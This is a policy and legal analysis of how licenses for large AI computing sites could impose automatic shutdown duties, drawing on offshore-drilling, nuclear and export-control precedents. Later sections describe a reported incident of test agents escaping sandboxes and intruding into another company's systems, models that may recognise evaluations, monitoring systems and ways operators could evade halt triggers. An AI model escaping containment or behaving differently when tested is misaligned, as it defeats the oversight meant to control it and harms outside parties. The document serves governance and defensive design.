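A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and rams on top of a well that can seal it in an emergency, if necessary by cutting through the drill pipe. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon accident, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) issued several new safety rules. In 2016 it consolidated and strengthened the well-control requirements (BSEE, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2019).

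Section 250.738 of Title 30 lists what an operator must do when something goes wrong with the preventer. If a control station or pod (a unit that sends hydraulic power to the preventer) does not function properly, the instruction in the eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment* is to "Suspend operations until that station or pod is operable." As with a reactor's LCOs, this duty applies even if the well itself is behaving normally. The crew looks for such faults through scheduled tests, alternating between the two control stations every week.

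To repair or replace the preventer, the operator must first put the well in a "safe, controlled condition" approved by BSEE's District Manager. It must then submit a revised permit with an independent third party's written statement on the work, and may not resume operations until the District Manager approves.

Other offshore duties apply even when no equipment has failed. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator that modifies the preventer in a way that changes its approved drawings "must suspend operations" until BSEE approves. If work inside a well's casing continues for more than 30 days after the last pressure test, the operator must stop as soon as practicable and check the casing. In water deeper than 400 meters, the operator of a floating rig must propose in its permit application the ocean current speeds at which it will shut down, move away or both.

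One provision may discourage operators from installing extra safety equipment. If a backup component that the rules do not require fails a test, the operator needs a third-party report and BSEE's approval before resuming operations. Amendments to this part of the rules were pending in July 2026.

### Stopping one step of a nuclear fuel process

Uranium enrichment plants have a rule similar to the partial shutdown clause for fuel reprocessing plants in section 50.36, introduced earlier. Under section 76.87, set out in NRC's *Technical safety requirements*, when a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must either take the corrective action in the plant's response procedures or shut down the affected part. The operator need not shut that part down if doing so "would increase the risk" to the public or the staff. When one step of the process does not meet an LCO, the operator must stop that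 step or take a permitted remedial action.

Under section 50.36 of the eCFR, *Technical specifications*, a reprocessing plant that has shut down even part of its process after exceeding a safety limit needs the NRC's authorization to resume. Section 76.87 doesn't require authorization to restart, but the enrichment operator must review the event, record its cause and notify the NRC if another rule requires it.

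Neither section states who decides whether stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. In an emergency, the operator will almost always decide. The exception makes sense for a chemical process, where halting one step may leave material in a dangerous state, but a drafter who copies it should require the operator to record its reasons for continuing.

### Rules and orders at British nuclear sites

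The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same standard conditions to every nuclear site license. Condition 23, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the operator to produce a safety case, a documented argument that an operation is safe. The safety case identifies limits, called "operating rules", which the operator must follow "at all times". Condition 27 prohibits running a plant unless its safety devices are "properly connected and in good working order". An operator that can no longer meet one of these conditions must stop or be in breach, although neither condition mentions a shutdown.

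These conditions contain no numbers or deadlines of their own. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, updated in August 2026, explains that an operating rule may allow time to repair equipment, bring in a substitute or shut down before a breach occurs, and that "at all times" may in some cases mean a check once per shift. ONR approves only the operating rules it selects. The operator can change the others through its own internal process, so those rules are less firmly fixed than a US reactor's technical specifications.

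Under Condition 31, by contrast, the operator must shut down any plant, operation or process "if so directed by ONR", within the period ONR sets, and needs ONR's consent to restart. The duty to shut down therefore arises only when ONR gives an order, not automatically. A British site is subject to both kinds of condition, and a compute license could also combine them.

### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Who or what measures it | Time allowed | What stops | Who permits restart |
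|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine, working places and intake air | Methane at 1.0%, then 1.5% | Crew and gas monitors | None stated | Machinery and work in the affected area; at 1.5%, people leave too | Operator, once below 1.0% |
| Incinerator under section 63.1206 | Limit exceeded, or monitor or cutoff system faulty | Continuous instruments | None, or up to one minute for pumpable waste | Waste feed | Operator, once within limits |
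| Offshore well, faulty control station or pod | Equipment does not function properly | Crew, partly through scheduled tests | None stated | Operations | Operator, once repaired |
| Offshore well, preventer repair | Need to repair or replace it | Operator | None stated; well made safe first | Operations | BSEE |
| Reprocessing plant | Safety limit exceeded | Operator | None stated | Affected part, or all if required | NRC |
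| Enrichment plant | Safety limit exceeded | Operator | None stated | Affected part | No permission required by section 76.87 |
| UK conditions 23 and 27 | Operating rule not met, or safety device not working | Operator's checks | Any period the operating rule allows | Operation concerned | Operator, once compliant |
| UK condition 31 | ONR's direction | ONR | Period ONR sets | Whatever ONR specifies | ONR |

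Operators can usually restart without the regulator's approval once a reading has returned to normal or a broken part works again. Regulators tend to require approval when a safety limit has been breached or the protective equipment has changed, because in those cases a normal reading does not prove that the plant is safe.

### Choices for a drafter

An automatic stop is faster than a human one and does not depend on a foreman's willingness to lose production. But it gives the operator a reason to disable the device, especially if it trips without cause, as the monitor at Upper Big Branch did. Treating a broken monitor as a trigger closes one loophole but causes more unwanted stops. A drafter who chooses an automatic stop should also require reliable sensors, regular tests and a record of every bypass, and should keep the human duty to shut down as a fallback, as the incinerator rule does.

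A partial stop costs less, and operators may resist it less, but the license must define which part has to stop. The mining rule applies to the "affected area", and the crew decides how far that extends. The incinerator rule avoids this problem by naming a single input, the waste feed. The reprocessing clause allows a stop to be extended from one part to the whole plant, which is useful if a fault may spread, but someone must judge when the wider stop is required.

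The trigger can be a number or a judgment. "Does not function properly" covers faults that nobody foresaw, but leaves room for argument about a pod that responds slowly. A number is easier to enforce, as the Helen Mining case illustrates, but only if the staff can measure it. ONR advises inspectors to look for rules that are simple, unambiguous and based on things operators can readily measure. In ONR's example, the risk of an accidental chain reaction depends on the mass, enrichment and arrangement of the nuclear material, but the rule can simply limit a particular glovebox to one container of a specified type. Where an operator must use an indirect measure, ONR expects the safety case to justify the link between that measure and the hazard. It also expects a margin for instrument error, so that an apparently safe reading does not conceal a breach.

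Of all these facilities, the incinerator is most like a large computing site, because its operator can stop the hazardous activity by cutting off one input while the rest of the plant keeps running. At the example site, the software that assigns work to the accelerators could end the training run and refuse new training jobs. Power, cooling, monitoring and customer service would continue. The site would need time to save a checkpoint, just as the incinerator has a one-minute ramp-down.

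The resemblance is weaker in the trigger and in what remains after the stop. Incinerator operators can test how temperature and feed rate affect emissions, but AI developers have no comparably settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Waste left in the furnace burns up soon after the feed stops, whereas someone could still run a model after its training stops.

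## Finding a legal instrument that could carry the duty for AI computing sites

A US reactor cannot lawfully run without a license, and the duty to shut down is one of the license's terms. In early December 2026, no country or US state appeared to have an equivalent license for large AI computing sites. A US data center may need permits for its building and for the exhaust from its backup diesel generators, and China requires a telecommunications license from companies that sell data-center hosting. None of these depends on what the accelerators compute.

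A drafter therefore needs either a new law or an existing instrument that can take an extra condition. Either way, it matters whether the instrument applies to the site, the model or the developer, because one company may run the site while another develops the model. The site operator can stop the accelerators but may know little about what a customer is training on them. The developer knows its model but does not control the building if it rents the accelerators.

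### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main proposals for government approval cover models and developers, not computing sites.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most far-reaching. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before releasing a model (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described this as a permit system for work on "advanced" AI. Developers would also have to give the department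 complete access to their infrastructure, including data centers, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, has two provisions that would make developers stop. It would pause development of advanced AI until the department was running and had written its rules, and it would ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The ban resembles a self-executing duty, since a developer that found its model deceiving people would be in breach before any official had acted. To be workable, the ban would have to specify how quickly the developer must stop and what counts as having stopped.

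The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down an AI model. Certain companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. No company would have to shut down a model until DHS ordered it to. In November, Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress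 to pass the bill before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. A developer could not release an advanced model until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In September 2026, another group of senators was negotiating a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

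Two other proposals deal with data centers themselves. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, in its March 2026 U.S. Senate text, would halt construction of new ones. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a report on the security of data centers, model weights and open-source software.

| Proposal | What it would control | Who would have to stop |
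|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers and their models | Developers of advanced AI, until rules exist; developers of banned systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers | A developer that receives an order from DHS |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Models | Developers may not release a model before it meets the criteria |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies and their models | A developer whose model the government blocks |
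| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction of sites | Builders of new sites |

### Export licenses for chips

Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced US chips to many destinations. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, 2026, extends this system to how foreign data centers use the chips. The rule targets data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

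The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. A chip's score on this measure is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That would be less than 1% of the accelerators at the example site.

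Suppose the example site were in Japan, had H100s and rented 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those chips would total about 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. Renting the customer 300 more would raise the total to about 12.6 million, so the operator would need a license before agreeing. The rule also applies to a change of use after export, so it would cover the new contract even if the chips' original exporter had nothing to do with it. Sites networked to work as one count as a single site, so the operator could not avoid the rule by splitting the customer's work between two linked buildings.

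This rule is the closest thing in force to a self-executing duty for AI computing sites. The trigger is a numerical threshold, and the operator must refuse the extra business without waiting for an official's order. Sites already over the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions." However, the trigger depends on who the customer is, so a dangerous model belonging to a Japanese company would not set it off. When the rule does apply, the operator only has to stop supplying the customers it covers.

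The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write conditions for running a data center into a chip license. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. It requires the final recipient to screen its customers rigorously to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A condition to halt a training run after a stated event would be the same general kind of requirement, but more demanding.

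Any such condition would have to serve national security or foreign policy, the purposes of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS justified the November rule partly by the risk that advanced models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, so a duty to halt when a model showed that ability would arguably fit. Enforcement would be quick compared with reactor licensing. BIS's regulations let it suspend or revoke a license without notice, and the 2018 act exempts most of its decisions from the usual federal rules on hearings and judicial review. If an operator abroad ignores a penalty, BIS can cut off its supply of new chips, but that would put little pressure on a site that already has all the chips it needs.

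The greater weakness of export licenses is that a site in the United States doesn't need one to buy chips from a US seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has come closer to approving data centers themselves abroad than at home. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) let data centers abroad receive advanced chips once BIS had vetted them.

### Land, electricity and government contracts

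A lease of federal land would cover the site itself. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its properties for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. As landlord, the department can set lease conditions that a tenant must accept before building, provided its legal power to lease the land allows those conditions. An executive order from January 2025 called for such leases to include terms on security and on evaluating the risks of models. President Trump revoked the order that July.

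The landlord agency would enforce a shutdown condition as a term of the contract. If its only remedy is to end the lease, the tenant stands to lose a data center worth billions of dollars, and the agency may be reluctant to impose that loss because a shutdown came six hours late. A drafter should therefore add smaller remedies, such as a payment for each hour of delay. Leasing is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the condition can build on private land.

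Every large site needs electricity, and Texas law already requires new ones to be equipped for disconnection. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, applies to customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, half the demand of the example site. Those that connect to the main Texas grid after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to disconnect customers in an emergency. As an emergency approaches, ERCOT may also tell a site with substantial backup generation to switch to it or reduce its demand.

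The state's Public Utility Commission enforces these terms, but its authority concerns the supply of power. It would probably need a new law to require a site to disconnect because of something a model had done. Even then, disconnection might not stop the accelerators, since a site with its own generators can keep running them. Congress may add other terms. Harder (2026) reports in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* that in October 2026 lawmakers were considering new costs and restrictions for data centers, along with faster construction of energy infrastructure.

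The federal government is also a customer, and it can refuse to buy AI services from a company that will not accept a shutdown term. Its standard contracts already include a stop-work clause, which lets the official in charge order a contractor to suspend work for up to 90 days. The clause requires the contractor to stop only when ordered, and the government normally has to compensate the contractor for the resulting costs. It also covers only work under that contract, so a site could suspend the government's jobs and keep training its own model.

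A purchasing condition that covered the whole site would be harder to defend in court. Federal appeals courts blocked a COVID-19 vaccination requirement for contractors in several states because they concluded that the procurement law behind it did not authorize such a broad health measure. A contractor could argue that a duty to halt training unrelated to its contract has just as little to do with economical purchasing.

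### The White House Accord and the state laws

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies' commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

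*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord could still be useful to a regulator later, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could help check whether a trigger had occurred.

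California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is binding. It applies most strictly to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not itself require a shutdown. If a company's framework includes a promise to halt, breaking that promise would violate the law, but the company may revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

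New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An earlier version would have prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that ban when they brought the law closer to California's.

None of these instruments obliges a site to stop because of what an AI model is or does. The export rule can make a foreign site stop serving certain customers, and the Texas law can make a site give up grid power. The Accord, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require anyone to shut down. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, but only after making a decision to do so. For US sites, a federal lease could impose a shutdown duty soonest, but only on companies that want the land. Covering all large sites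 would take a new law.

### A condition in the license and an order that comes later

A new law could provide for shutdown conditions in licenses, for shutdown orders, or for both. US nuclear law has both, so it shows how the two procedures differ.

A reactor operator knows its shutdown conditions before it accepts the license and can contest them while the application is pending. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act also entitles anyone whose interests the decision may affect to request a hearing, where the applicant has the burden of proof. After the final decision, a party has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. All of this happens before the reactor runs, and a delay leaves it idle.

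When the NRC issues an order to a plant that is already running, Section 2.202 of its rules requires the order to allege a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other sufficient facts, and to state what the NRC proposes to do. The operator can reply and demand a hearing, where the NRC's staff have the burden of proof, and can then take the case to the appeals court. Federal law also generally requires an agency to give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to suspend a license, unless the violation was willful or public safety requires otherwise.

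In urgent cases the NRC can make an order take effect immediately. The operator must then obey the order while contesting it, but can ask the hearing officer to lift the immediate effect. The operator must support that request with evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error," and the NRC staff must then show that they had adequate evidence.

| | Condition in the license | Order under section 2.202 |
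|---|---|---|
| Notice | The applicant sees it before accepting the license | The order states the alleged facts and the proposed action |
| Hearing | Before the license is final | After the order, even if it takes effect at once |
| Burden of proof | Applicant | NRC staff |
| Court review | After the licensing decision | After the NRC's final decision on the order |
| What has to be true for the plant to stop | The trigger has occurred | The facts justify stopping this plant now |

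Regulators can order a shutdown quickly once they have the facts. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. A list of broken pumps and pressure limits would not have covered that misconduct.

Adding a shutdown condition to an existing license is harder than including it from the start. The NRC would normally have to issue a rule or an order, and for a reactor it would also have to show that the extra safety justified the cost, unless the change was necessary for adequate protection of the public. An operator can consent in writing to an order and give up its right to a hearing, which is often the quickest way. AI computing sites have no licenses to amend, so a new law would have to specify how long existing sites may run before they need a license. The export rule's 90-day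 period is one precedent.

### Disputes over what the condition means

Self-executing duties only partly avoid legal fights. If the trigger occurs and the operator refuses to stop, the regulator still has to fine it, order it to stop or ask the government's lawyers to seek an injunction. The regulator's case is easier, though, because the regulator has to prove only that the trigger occurred and that the operator kept running.

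The operator can instead dispute what the condition means. In a reactor license, the word most open to dispute is probably "operable", which the NRC had to clarify in 1980.

Chip controls provide a more serious example, because the regulator changed its own position. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule greatly narrows that exemption, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-center arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on the old advice would have a strong argument, and US courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

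The wording of the condition determines how much the operator and the regulator can still argue about whether the model is too dangerous. Suppose the license for the example site required training to stop when the model "could give substantial help" to someone making a biological weapon. They would then argue about what help is substantial, which is nearly the same dispute, while the model was still training. If the license instead required training to stop after an hour without working security monitoring, they could disagree about little more than the time recorded in a log.

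Some disputes will remain, so the license should provide for what happens during one. In the first clause for the example site, the operator has to stop while the argument continues, and the regulator has to answer quickly because each day of a mistaken stop is expensive:

> Clause 1. When a trigger listed in this license occurs, the operator shall stop the activities the license names, by the deadline it sets, without waiting for an order. A dispute over the license's meaning or a request for a hearing does not suspend this duty. The regulator shall answer written questions about a trigger's meaning within 72 hours. This clause does not limit the regulator's power to order a stop.

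The 72-hour deadline is illustrative, and a regulator without enough technical staff could not meet it. The operator should also be able to ask its questions before anything goes wrong.

### Whether to license computing sites at all

The best-known case for regulating AI through its hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. They argue that the chips for advanced AI are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large collections of them are detectable, their quantity is measurable, governments can deny access to them, and only a few companies make them. They also warn that controls on computing power can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and may become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

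These features suit a shutdown duty because an inspector can visit a 150-megawatt building, and the people inside it can turn the accelerators off. A license also gives the regulator the most influence before the site opens, when refusal does the public little harm. Casar argued more generally for binding rules, telling reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

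Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and danger is uncertain and changes quickly, so a rule based on the amount of computing can miss risky models and burden harmless ones. This is a strong objection to using a site's size to decide which models are dangerous, but a weaker one if size only determines which sites need a license and separate triggers determine when they must stop. Small sites would still not need a license.

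Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI is neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of building capable models to keep falling, so that a licensing system would miss more and more developers, and they thought licenses would strengthen the largest companies. Small developers would not have to apply for a site license with a high threshold, but they might still pay more for computing if fewer companies could afford to run licensed sites.

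Others favor government action but disagree about its form. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supports evaluating models because it would build the institutions and knowledge that effective governance needs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach," according to Roll Call. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) objects that shutdown proposals leave dangerously unclear who decides, what stops and when a stop is justified. A license condition would have to settle all three questions in advance. This is an advantage if the drafter can do it, but if nobody can, it is a reason not to license.

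The case for licensing sites is strongest where the operator is also the developer, as at the example site. It is weaker where the operator rents accelerators to others, because a customer may encrypt its work or move a training run to another site when the first one stops. The export rule's treatment of linked sites suggests a partial answer: apply a stop to every licensed site working on the same run. The developer would also need its own duty to tell each operator when a trigger occurs, because operators would not otherwise see the test results.

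## Choosing the events that trigger a halt

Clause 1 of the example site's license obliges the operator to stop when a trigger listed in the license occurs, so the next step is to write that list.

### Four tests of a trigger

A good trigger passes four tests:

- The operator can observe it with instruments and staff that the site actually has.
- Two honest engineers with the same records would agree on whether it has happened.
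- It comes before the harm, early enough for a stop to prevent something.
- Evading it is expensive, or leaves traces that an inspector can find.

Few events pass all of these tests. A trigger such as "the model is becoming dangerous" would come early, but engineers would argue for weeks about whether it had been met. Waiting until the model has caused a death would settle the argument too late. The failure of protective equipment is usually both early and clear, which helps explain why reactor LCOs deal mostly with pumps, generators and instruments. Equipment triggers can still fail the last test, as at Upper Big Branch, where a single electrician disabled a methane monitor.

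### What the reactor criteria would select

Section 50.36 requires an LCO for anything that meets at least one of four criteria. The NRC wrote the criteria for reactors, but a drafter can ask the same questions about a computing site.

Criterion 1 covers instruments that detect a "significant abnormal degradation" of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water. At a computing site, the nearest equivalent is the isolation around AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by running code or using other software. Developers often test agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. Criterion 1 would cover the logs and alarms that show an agent getting out of its sandbox.

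The criterion also requires the instrument to "indicate in the control room", and a case from July 2026 shows what can happen when a warning doesn't reach the people who could act on it. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen in late May that agents were using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing.

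Criterion 2 covers the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes. For a training run, these might be that the agents have no internet access and can use only certain tools, and that the run stays within a stated amount of computation. This criterion is the hardest to transfer because it requires an accident analysis to exist already. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration. In the meantime, a regulator could at least require each developer to list its assumptions.

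Criterion 3 covers equipment on the "primary success path", the sequence of equipment and actions that the analysis relies on to limit an accident. At a computing site, this would be the equipment that ends jobs, cuts the network connection and locks the model's weights. OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A license based on criterion 3 would prohibit training at the site while such a mechanism was broken.

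Criterion 4 adds anything that operating experience or a risk study has shown to be significant. In 1995 an industry commenter asked the NRC to delete the reference to experience, calling it subjective. According to the Federal Register notice, the agency refused because not all risk models were sophisticated enough to capture everything operators had learned. It had already used qualitative reviews of experience and risk to identify four reactor systems that met the criterion. AI has far less quantified risk analysis than nuclear power, so the criterion would have to rely mostly on experience, which usually becomes available only after something has gone wrong. After the July incident, for example, it would select the shared internal services that connect supposedly separate sandboxes.

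The four criteria apply only to limiting conditions for operation (LCOs), not to safety limits. An agent's escape or the theft of a model resembles a breached safety limit, because a barrier has already failed. A broken monitor is more like an unmet LCO.

### Monitoring out of service

The first candidate trigger is the loss of required monitoring, which includes both the software that watches agents and the people who answer its alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning.

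An operator can measure what share of agent runs the monitoring system covers, how long alerts take, and how many planted test events it catches. The planted events matter most, because a monitor can be switched on and still miss events. They serve the same purpose as the monthly start test of a reactor's diesel generator. The reactor definition of "operable" is also useful, because monitoring would then count as in service only if it could perform its function, with working logs and enough staff to respond.

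Software updates and crashed log servers will interrupt monitoring for a few minutes at a time. These outages are mostly harmless, and the license can allow time for repair.

The operator has a financial reason to monitor less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If the example site ran agents on 40,000 accelerators, monitoring them would take about 8,000 more. An operator could use fewer of these extra accelerators by making the detectors less sensitive or by classifying certain runs as exempt. The license should therefore set a pass mark for the planted tests and specify which runs need monitoring. OpenAI's own rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

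### An agent outside its permitted environment

To detect an escape, the operator needs a written list of the systems each agent may contact and network logs to check against that list. Outsiders may notice an escape first, as when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Most false alarms would probably come from mistakes in the list, such as an engineer forgetting to include a website that the task requires. Agents may also try to reach forbidden systems and fail. If every blocked attempt triggered a halt, the site might rarely run, so only an agent that gets through should trigger one.

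Some alarms will be ambiguous. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A license could likewise put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI had also automated part of the response, so that work stops when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

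An operator could evade the trigger by listing very many permitted systems, or by calling the activity a test. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the second tactic possible because, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, companies would have to report events such as a loss of control only when they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face, so the reporting duty might well not have covered the incident. A license should state that the trigger applies during tests.

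### Suspected theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. Signs of theft include an unexplained transfer out of the site and access by someone with no reason to open the files. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to monitor access to weights and install decoy weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open decoys, so access to them is stronger evidence of theft than an unusually large transfer, which may just be a backup.

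"Suspected theft" is too vague a trigger for a license. Engineers may disagree about whether a password used at 3 a.m. is enough to suspect theft, or whether they need proof that a file has been taken. An operator could also keep few records so that it never has grounds for suspicion. The license should instead list the signs that trigger a halt and require the operator to treat missing access logs as a monitoring failure. If one of those signs is the opening of a decoy file, an intruder could open one on purpose to shut down a competitor.

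This trigger often comes too late, because stopping the accelerators does not retrieve a stolen copy of the model. A halt helps if the intruder is still inside, because it can protect other models and later checkpoints.

### A dangerous capability without the matching safeguards

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, which developers estimate with tests and expert judgment. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", includes a model that can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Engineers acting in good faith could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened".

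The exact wording of a trigger can move the date of a halt by weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, a model it was developing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A trigger requiring proof would have taken effect 25 days later than one that applied as soon as the developer could not rule the capability out. The earlier trigger stops more harmless models, but the later one lets a developer delay a halt by leaving its tests unfinished.

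Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to apply. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), the threshold is met if either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. The policy defines this speed-up as a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

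To apply this test, the company must estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. In July 2026 it decided that overall progress would not cross the threshold if it held steady only because AI made up for a slowdown elsewhere. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

A developer can fail to discover a capability, deliberately or not, by testing late or badly. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A model may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more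 often than the company believes.

A drafter can avoid some of this difficulty by making a missing protection the trigger for a halt. An engineer can check whether a required test is overdue or a required safeguard is not in place. Someone must still judge capability, but they do so to determine which safeguards the operator needs before training reaches a dangerous stage.

### Training beyond the authorized computation

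Operators can count computation more easily than they can measure capability. Suppose 60,000 of the example site's accelerators train its frontier model, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but achieves 40% of that. Together they perform 60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ per day. If the license authorized 10²⁶ operations, the amount that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, the run would reach its limit in about 48 days, and the operator would know this weeks ahead.

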